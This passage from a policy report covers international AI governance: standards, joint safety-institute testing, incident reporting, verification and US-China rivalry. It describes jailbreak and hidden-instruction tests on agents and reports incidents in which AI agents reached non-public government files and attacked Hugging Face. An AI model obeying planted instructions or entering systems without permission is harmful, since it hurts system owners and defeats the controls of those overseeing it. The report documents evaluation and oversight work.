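These standards are also not enough for the EU, because ISO/IEC 42001 mainly covers risks to an organisation and its aims, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. In May 2023 the Commission therefore asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they agreed on special measures to speed up the work, aiming to finish by late 2026. The first major draft, on quality management, went out for public comment that month. The Commission gave the missing standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

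Even these standards are for high-risk systems. For frontier models, the act lets companies rely on the code of practice until a European standard exists.

An ISO standard typically takes about three years because national delegations have to agree on a draft, comment on it and vote. A detailed test for frontier models could be out of date before publication, which is a good reason to standardise slower-moving matters first, such as how to document a test or qualify an auditor. But American and Chinese experts both take part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI, so its texts are harder to dismiss as the product of one bloc.

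### What mutual recognition would need

Mutual recognition would spare the Korean company from proving the same thing several times. The laws could differ, but each government would have to be satisfied that the other's tests or documents served the same purpose and came from someone competent.

Current American law leaves little room for accepting foreign incident reports in place of domestic ones. California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. It has no such provision for foreign rules, so a report to the EU would not satisfy California's requirement. New York has a similar clause, but still requires a copy of every report that a company sends to the federal authorities. Both legislatures would have to amend their laws before a European or Korean filing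 could be treated as equivalent.

The EU has more experience with mutual recognition. Under its agreements with several countries, including the United States and Japan, each side accepts certain product tests or inspections by the other. The AI Act lets foreign testing bodies covered by such an agreement assess high-risk systems. But these bodies have no role in approving general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises directly. Mutual recognition for frontier models would therefore need a new arrangement between the Commission and foreign regulators or safety institutes.

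A test result applies to a particular version of a model with particular safeguards, and a company may change either the following week. Before accepting another government's test results, a government would need to know what the testers had tried, how much access they had and what they had left out, though some of this would be secret. It would also need the right to run its own checks and to stop accepting results if the other government lowered its standards.

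The harder problem is that companies still do most of the testing themselves. If the EU accepted a Californian transparency report today, it would mostly be accepting the developer's account of its own model. Recognising each other's reports would mean more if governments first agreed on who is qualified to test. ISO/IEC 42006 similarly sets out who is qualified to audit management systems. Japan AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) lists international standards and conformity assessment, the formal checking of products against standards, among the institute's main areas of work.

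This kind of trust builds slowly. The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that covered inspections of medicine factories, but did not fully accept each other's inspections of factories making human medicines until 2019. A quicker first step is to map one set of rules onto another, so that a company can see which evidence it can use for both. Singapore and the United States did this for their voluntary AI guidelines in 2023. Korea's draft rules map Korean duties onto the American risk management framework and the EU act. A mapping doesn't bind either regulator to accept the evidence, but it would show the Korean company which tests it could run once and which it would have to repeat.

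## Whether test results and incident reports can be shared and checked across borders

A regulator in Paris can rely on a test run in Seoul only if its own testers would get much the same result. The safety institutes in the Network have been testing the same models together to see how often their results agree. Their first scores differed by several points even on school arithmetic, which is much easier to mark than a test of whether a model helps with weapons.

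Incident reports raise a different problem, because the company that knows what its model did may be in one country and the owner of the affected computers in another. Under most reporting rules, the report goes to a regulator in neither country.

### Three joint exercises

The Network has published three joint tests. The institutes wanted to learn how to test together, so they treated the models' scores as secondary.

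| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | Published February 2025 | Published July 2025 |
| Institutes | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | The same nine as the second |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each of two parts |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | About 700 prompts on privacy, copyright, crime and jailbreaks | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking exercises |
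| Languages | 14, tested only by the American institute | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that in the first exercise Llama answered 89.9 per cent of the maths problems correctly in Singapore's initial test, 94.8 per cent in Britain's and 96.4 per cent in America's. The three teams then exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long an answer it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

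The reading test produced a larger gap, though this time none of the institutes had made a mistake. The British institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean institute added four worked examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent time refining the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. The institutes did not declare one score correct, because the right amount of effort depends on what a test is for. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the highest score is usually the most relevant, since an attacker can refine instructions too.

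The second exercise dealt with safeguards in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, people judged 85 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, with only about half the responses acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. But on privacy, the models did worse in English than in some other languages.

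The institutes also had another AI model mark the answers, which is much cheaper than paying people. The AI marker disagreed with human markers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers too readily when they included a warning. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the tested model explained what the test would need and then advised consulting a lawyer or a testing service. The AI marker accepted that answer, but the human marker did not.

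Some disagreements arose because laws differ between countries. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which marked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

### Testing agents

The third joint exercise tested agents, which can use software tools as well as answer questions. The institutes published the results when they met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking.

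Agents did much worse than the chatbots in the earlier exercise. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates on fraud and leaks of about 46 per cent for one model and 23 per cent for the other. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete one, so these rates do not measure danger alone. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. The AI markers were also less reliable than in the earlier exercise. Their verdicts differed from people's on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the marker and the language.

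The Farsi results show that a good score can be misleading. When harmless requests led agents to files containing hidden malicious instructions, the agents resisted those instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers concluded that the agents were less able to carry out the instructions in Farsi, not more cautious. They expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

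In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same exercises and then varied the settings. Faults in the test environment were common. A keyword search found signs of faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file that did not exist, and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A regulator who saw only the final score would have underestimated the model's capabilities.

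A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choices are. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier set of exercises by 39 per cent and had little effect on the other model. The body of the report and its closing summary differ on which model had the large drop. The detailed figures support the body, so anyone who adjusted their tests based on the summary would have adjusted them for the wrong model.

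The American institute is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the hacking tests used software it had written. It has since worked with Britain to assess Kimi K3, a more important model. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a smaller test that South Korea and Singapore ran on their own, on whether agents leak data during routine office and customer-service work. The two countries wanted to study more closely why agents mishandle sensitive data and why human and automated markers disagree, and to make the tasks more realistic, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*.

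### Why competent teams get different scores

Ordinary choices add up quickly. Suppose, for example, that two teams give the same model 100 hacking tasks. The model always solves 40, never solves 30, and solves each of the other 30 about one time in five.

1. **Attempts.** Team A lets the model try each task once. It solves the 40 easy tasks and about six of the uncertain ones, so it scores 46. Team B allows ten tries and counts a task as solved if any of them works. The chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent, so the model solves about 27 of the uncertain tasks and scores 67.
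2. **Prompts.** Team B improves its instructions, which doubles the chance of success on each uncertain task to two in five. The model now solves nearly all of them in ten tries, and its score rises to 70.
3. **Tools.** Team A's test environment lacks a program that ten of the easy tasks need, so its score falls to 36.
4. **Grading.** Team A's software rejects four correct answers because the model wrote them in an unexpected format. The score is now 32.

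If a company had promised to stop at 50, Team A's result would let it continue and Team B's would not.

The number of attempts matters this much only when a model solves many tasks on some attempts and fails them on others. In the easier set of hacking exercises, this was true of 45 of the 79 tasks for one model and 39 for the other. Counting a task as solved if any of ten tries succeeded would therefore have produced a far higher score than averaging the tries.

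Other choices mattered less than in the example. Taking away one tool or adding instructions to reason step by step did not significantly change the hacking scores, and doubling the text the models could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Both models were fairly weak, though, and a more capable one might have used the extra tokens. Seah and colleagues recommend trying different settings on a few typical tasks before starting the full test.

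### What the institutes agreed afterwards

In February 2026 the Network published practices its members had agreed on for automated tests, along with questions they had not settled. It completed its first full guidance in July. According to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance is meant for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. It covers how to choose a test that fits its purpose, which settings to keep the same, how to draw out a model's full abilities, and what records to keep. The UK AI Security Institute says the members will turn next to agents, where the joint tests had gone worst.

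Following this guidance would have prevented Singapore's first maths score, or at least made its cause easier to find. Two countries that used different secret tasks still could not compare their hacking scores, and the guidance sets no threshold for when a score is too high.

The need for secrecy limits how much the institutes can share. In an essay published alongside the guidance, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method. But it would withhold material on weapons and hacking, and the details of successful jailbreaks. Publishing these could help an attacker, and a developer could train its next model on the test questions.

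The Paris Declaration has the same limit, since its signatories agreed to publish only non-sensitive findings. Their shared repository may therefore gain results on bias or reliability fastest and contain the least about weapons, where governments most need to compare findings.

Political purposes also affect how much outsiders trust the work. The American government takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). This doesn't make the arithmetic less sound, but a Chinese official who wanted to reject a method as Western could cite the statement.

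### What companies tell the OECD

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process is meant to make companies' own reports comparable. Japan started the process during its 2023 G7 presidency, and it produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework for the code since February 2025.

A company that takes part answers a common set of questions and the OECD publishes the answers. The original questionnaire has seven parts:

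- how the company identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages them and protects its systems;
- what it publishes about its models;
- who is responsible inside the company, and how it handles incidents;
- how it labels AI-generated content or traces its origin;
- what safety research it pays for;
- how its work benefits people and the wider world.

Twenty organisations answered in the first round in spring 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT.

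Because companies all answer the same questions, it is easier to notice what one has left out. But companies write the answers themselves, and the OECD does not inspect their records or test their models. Two developers could both say that they test for dangerous capabilities before release, even if one spends an afternoon on it and the other spends three months. The framework also covers how a company handles incidents in general, so it does not replace prompt reports of particular incidents.

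The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, around the time its digital ministers met. Tanner and colleagues note that the texts G7 leaders adopted at Évian a month later did not mention the process, although the leaders did discuss sharing information about incidents. That is a poor sign for a voluntary scheme, because companies have less reason to fill in a long questionnaire if heads of government show no interest in the answers.

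### The Australian portal incident

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal. The company learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

For at least six weeks, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then took between 10 and 40 days to report the incident, depending on when in August it found out. Reporting deadlines generally start when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, so none of them would have shortened the time before OpenAI found out.

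Most of the existing rules would not clearly have shortened the second part either:

- **California.** A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but most of the categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Reaching files on a website is not enough by itself.
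- **New York.** The 72-hour deadline applies to similar incidents and does not take effect until January 2027.
- **The European code.** OpenAI has signed it, and it allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. This is the best candidate. OpenAI could still have argued that the breach was not serious, or that an event in Australia was outside the code's scope.
- **Australia.** Privacy law requires an organisation to give notice when a breach of personal information it holds is likely to cause serious harm. That duty would fall on the agency responsible for the portal, not on the company whose agent got in.

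If the European code did apply, OpenAI would have owed its report to the European Commission, and the Australian government would have had to wait for the Commission to pass it on. The report California requires would go to a state office. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September links only those two governments.

These rules base reporting on the harm an incident does, which makes sense because regulators don't want thousands of trivial reports. But when an agent enters a government system without permission, its developer's controls have failed, whether or not the files were important. A rule for such cases would require developers to monitor where their agents go and to notify the owner within a few days if an agent enters a system without permission.

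The Paris Declaration, which came two months later, is closer to this idea than the laws are. Its signatories recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information on serious "AI control incidents" and other warning signs of serious harm. However, the text published by the Government of the Netherlands sets no deadline and does not list Australia as a signatory.

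### How ready governments are to share reports

The World Internet Conference reported that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed, at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The assessment checked for public evidence of 22 indicators, in six groups, up to 31 August 2026. The evidence could be a law, an institution, a standard, or an arrangement for testing or international cooperation. Incident reporting was one of several weak indicators. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had stable arrangements for limiting what deployed AI systems are allowed to do, or for governing data, supply chains and open-source AI. The assessment also found clear gaps in emergency response, in learning from incidents, and in cross-border exercises, where governments would practise handling an incident together.

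The method favors countries that publish. A government could score well for a well-written procedure that nobody has used, and would score badly if its security agencies exchanged reports with an ally only in private. The 24 countries are not a random sample, so the percentage is weak evidence about other governments. If countries with more AI activity were more likely to be included, the global share would probably be even lower.

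The report's writing team came mainly from Chinese institutions, and the conference has close ties to the Chinese government, which is a reason to be careful with comparisons between countries. The report discourages such comparisons anyway. It is not purely a Chinese document, since Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led it and people from SaferAI and the British Standards Institution contributed. Its finding about incident reporting also doesn't make anyone look good.

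Incident counts from different countries also cannot be compared until governments agree on what to count. The conference counts something as an AI incident only if it causes harm such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, an infringement of rights or loss of property. A government that used this definition might record the Australian case as a near miss, or not at all.

### Ways to check a company's or a country's word

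The recipient of a shared report still has to decide whether to believe it. Governments and researchers have proposed several ways to check its accuracy.

| Method | Could detect | Would probably miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Dangerous abilities or weak safeguards in one version of a model | Later changes, and abilities the testers failed to draw out | In use, mostly with the developer's consent |
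| Embedded evaluators | Skipped tests, internal misuse, incidents the company has not reported | Anything outside the systems they can see | Beginning at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Audits | Missing records and broken procedures | A procedure that was followed but doesn't work | Auditors exist, but they have no common standard for frontier safety |
| Chip and data-centre monitoring | Large undeclared training runs, missing chips | What a model can do, small training runs, copied weights | Mostly proposals |

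**Outside testing** has the longest record, and its limits are scientific as well as political. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to know whether results hold outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to groups of agents. The Network's experience with agents supports this.

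**Embedded evaluators** work inside a company for longer periods, so they can look at how it trains, monitors and uses its models. They would be the most likely to find an incident like the Australian one early, provided they could read the agents' activity logs.

Evaluators' independence is harder to secure. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that a frontier company should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. It also says that companies should give access to several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their methods, findings, terms of access and disagreements, and that evaluators should examine any significant incident that caused harm.

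The forum is an industry group for evaluators, so its members would benefit from more of this work. But under its conditions, an evaluator with a profitable consulting contract at the company being evaluated would have to give up either the contract or the evaluation work. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues in its title that access alone is not enough. An evaluator can spend a year inside a company and learn little if nobody has decided what to look for or which findings would matter.

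Companies object mainly on security grounds, because every additional person with access to model weights or training methods could leak them or have a password stolen. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring evaluators to work only on company machines, but this also makes it easier for the company to watch and limit what the evaluators do.

Restrictions based on nationality make the problem worse. When the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June, foreign nationals needed an export licence to use them, even if they worked for the company. A British or Japanese evaluator would presumably have needed one too. A foreign government that relied on embedded staff could therefore lose its ability to examine a model just when the US government considered it most dangerous.

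**Audits** need less access. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, who approved a release and whether anyone followed up a warning. The auditors that the White House Accord requires would do some of this for six American companies. Financial auditors already do similar work, and auditors can report a conclusion without publishing the secret documents behind it. But a foreign regulator would need to know how an auditor reached a conclusion before accepting it, and the accord sets no common method. A yearly audit would also be too slow to catch most incidents while they could still be contained.

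**Chip and data-centre monitoring** is the only one of these methods that could reveal a project its developer had not declared. In Belfield's plan, the largest data centres would send auditors regular anonymised reports on how they used their chips. Belfield also mentions cryptographic challenges, which a chip might answer slowly if it were busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors would check the chips for tampering and compare their findings with the reports.

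Random checks detect large diversions of chips more reliably than small ones. Suppose a company has secretly moved 10 per cent of the chips registered at a site. An inspector who looks for 50 chips chosen at random has a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>). If only 1 per cent are missing, the chance falls to about 40 per cent, and the inspector would need to look for about 300 chips to raise it to 95 per cent. Since a frontier model requires a great many chips, the checks would work best against the most serious cheating. They would not detect chips that never entered Belfield's proposed registry, such as smuggled ones or those a country makes for itself.

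Most of this doesn't exist internationally, and Belfield would build monitoring features into the chips only after the registry and random audits were in place. States would also object strongly, because the same buildings may hold military or intelligence work, and a government that buys foreign chips might suspect that a location-reporting feature could also be used to switch them off. Anonymised reports and cryptographic challenges reveal less than a full inspection, but they also make it easier for a cheat to explain away an odd result.

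Chip monitoring would not have helped Australia, because the agent could have been running on registered chips in a declared data centre, and an inspector would have found no chips missing.

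## Whether rivalry between the United States and China leaves room for common rules

Inspectors could check American and Chinese data centres only if both governments agreed. Either government may believe AI is dangerous and still refuse to slow down, for fear that the other would use the time to get ahead. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others do, helps explain when that fear rules out an agreement.

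### A game with two tables

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race, by training new models as fast as they can, or to hold back until they have better safeguards. The numbers that follow are invented. Each country starts with 10 points. A country that races alone gains 3 points from its lead, and the other loses 5. Racing also makes accidents more likely, and an accident can harm both countries wherever it starts, so both lose 2 points for each country that races.

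In each cell, the American score comes first and the Chinese score second.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| **US races** | 11, 3 | 6, 6 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 11 points by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 6 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 6 points each, although each would have got 10 if both had held back. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, because each side would do better by breaking it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

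Now suppose both governments decide that accidents are twice as costly, so each country that races costs both of them 4 points.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 1, 9 |
| **US races** | 9, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States now has no reason to break an agreement that China is keeping, because it would get 9 points instead of 10. But if it expects China to race, it should race too, because it would get 2 points instead of 1. This game is known as a stag hunt, and both mutual restraint and a race are stable outcomes. With these numbers, each country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that the other will.

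As in this example, a government can move from the first table to the second by changing its mind about accidents. Joint work by Chinese and Western scientists could help bring about that change. If each country that raced lowered both countries' scores by 6 points, holding back would be best even against a rival that raced.

Beliefs about the value of a lead matter just as much. With the original accident cost of 2, racing alone would stop being worthwhile if a lead were worth 1 point instead of 3. Trump seems to value a lead far more highly. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins".

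Verification can make cheating the worse choice even if neither of these beliefs changes. In the first table, suppose inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of catching a country that cheats early enough for the other country to join the race. The cheating country would then get 11 points six times out of ten and 6 points the other four, for an average of 9, which is less than the 10 points it would get by keeping the agreement. With these numbers, any chance of detection above 20 per cent would be enough.

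But both governments have to believe that the second table describes their situation. If American leaders believe the first one does, they will race, and Chinese leaders who expect this will race too, however worried they are about accidents.

The game leaves out a lot, including that companies make many of the real decisions and that governments can change course if a rival cheats. That ability makes restraint easier to maintain, but it matters little to a government that thinks a short lead could be decisive.

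### A published model of AI races

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) developed a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety.

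A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and sets its safety at *s*. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be its average score. If it let the leader win, it would score (1 − *e*)*s* on average. The leader can therefore raise its safety until these two scores are equal, at *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader raised its safety further, the second team would cut its own to overtake.

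With a lead of 0.2 and the highest possible enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

In a model of teams racing to develop AI, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that having more teams generally makes a disaster more likely. To their surprise, teams also take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, because close rivals then know that cutting corners could decide the race. Openness about capabilities alone might therefore do harm. An agreement would need teams to prove how careful they are being, but teams in the model have no way to do so.

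In the model, only first place matters and safety always slows developers down. The second assumption is too simple, since carelessness can also slow a developer down. OpenAI, for example, lost weeks of training after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### What the two governments have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The step was narrow and required little of either government, because neither had said it wanted to leave the decision to a machine, and neither offered the other a way to check. American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI in Geneva that May, but they held no second round before Biden left office.

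Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, the White House announced that the two countries would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" (*President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). The results on AI were vague. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford's DigiChina, called the promise of the new consultation channels uncertain.

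On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The negotiators kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that the alerts would cover incidents that threaten national security.

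Within a week, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match almost word for word, though the White House wrote "SI" and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The White House had said the leaders agreed to use Trump's term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

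Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. But Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI is always under human control, which seems to require some change.

The result of the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, is much less certain. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

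According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but does not specifically address military decisions. China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout, and the US government had not yet published its own when NDTV reported on the talks.

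In the same interview, Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. A rule for all military decisions could cover a drone choosing its target, while a rule for major operations might cover only the order to begin one. This difference will matter to armed forces. In September, Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

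In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "globalist regulation," but he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. Neither leader has named a specific rule. Trump may have meant that each country would adopt similar rules of its own, which would fit his preference for national control.

### What remains undone

The incident channel was not operating in mid-November. Senior officials were still mostly contacting each other directly, according to a Reuters report that VOA relayed. The governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

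A government can also share only what it knows. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, points out that neither federal law nor the White House Accord requires American developers to tell the government about safety incidents. Chinese companies must report serious incidents, but several agencies share responsibility for AI, and some lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at research institutes that have no power to demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal logs.

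Suppose the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government portal in June had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead. OpenAI did not know about the Australian case for at least six weeks, so the American government would have had nothing to report. Chinese officials might have found the intruder first and taken it for an American spying operation. A working channel between the two governments would at least have let them ask about it. American officials could then have questioned OpenAI, though the Chinese would still have had to decide whether to believe the answer.

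United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the United States and China had confirmed that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would be a useful start because neither country would have to reveal what its own models can do.

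Trump and Xi have another chance to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend (АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). According to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026), the main topics are simpler regulation, energy security and new technologies, so leaders could easily discuss AI without discussing its safety.

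Beijing may also decide on its own to limit the release of the most advanced models. Delo reports that Beijing has sent officials from the internet regulator and the planning agency to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits. Such limits would give American leaders better evidence of China's willingness to hold back than any joint statement has.

### Do chip controls buy time or destroy trust?

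Export controls are meant to increase the American lead, but they may also increase enmity. In the race model, the leader's safety level depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4.

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, though companies based in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi. China can still buy Nvidia's less advanced H200 chip under licence, but Bessent says it has ordered few.

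The case for the controls is that a developer can wait for better safeguards if its closest rival is a year behind rather than a month. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, would be much harder to justify if a Chinese company could overtake it in that time. The United States could also offer to relax some controls in return for inspections. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told NDTV's news service that stopping the "spiral" of new export controls was very important for China.

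But American developers have no duty to spend the extra time their lead over China gives them on safety. Bessent described the lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and said "we must stay ahead". If the United States must always keep as much of its lead as possible, there will never be a good time to slow down.

Opponents argue that the controls make Chinese leaders less likely to trust American proposals. A government that thinks the United States wants to keep it permanently behind will probably see a limit on training as another way to do that. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which is how Bessent explained the small number of H200 orders. If China succeeds, Washington will have less to offer.

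The November rule may also have lost the United States some goodwill in other countries. Only a day earlier, the State Department had announced the San Francisco Declaration on secure supply chains, which Singapore signed. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are founding members of China's new AI organisation, and the rule supports China's complaint that the United States withholds technology.

So far the controls have not stopped the talks. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for another foreign leader. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the Chinese readout of the meeting did not mention chips. It is therefore too strong, for now, to say that the controls "destroy trust". But everything the two governments have agreed on AI has required little sacrifice from either,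 so the talks are weak evidence that they could agree on a limit that required a major sacrifice.

The United States and China may soon find it harder to cooperate. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group says the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, are likely to press for stricter controls.

US export controls on AI chips would be easier to defend as a safety measure if Washington said what China could do to have them relaxed. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That condition depends on the age of the chips, so Chinese developers could not meet it sooner by testing their models better.

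### What Cold War arms control suggests

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits while they were still preparing for war with each other. In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war, they agreed to set up a hotline. Two months later, with Britain, they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because they could not agree on inspections.

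In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The first limits on their long-range missiles followed in 1972, and each side used satellites to check that the other complied. They agreed to regular inspections of each other's missile bases only in 1987.

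The AI incident channel resembles the 1971 promise, and Biden and Xi's statement was similarly narrow. By this comparison, the two governments have started sensibly, and the lack of a treaty after three meetings is not surprising.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging precedent. It banned the weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a laboratory is working on vaccines or weapons. Data centres present a similar problem because, unlike missile silos, they have both civilian and military uses.

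The comparison with nuclear arms control fails in other ways too:

- The Soviet and American governments controlled their own weapons, while private companies build most frontier models and earn money from them every day.
- Both governments understood what a nuclear war would do. With AI, even experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.
- Nine years passed between the hotline and the first missile limits. AI is developing too quickly for a delay that long.
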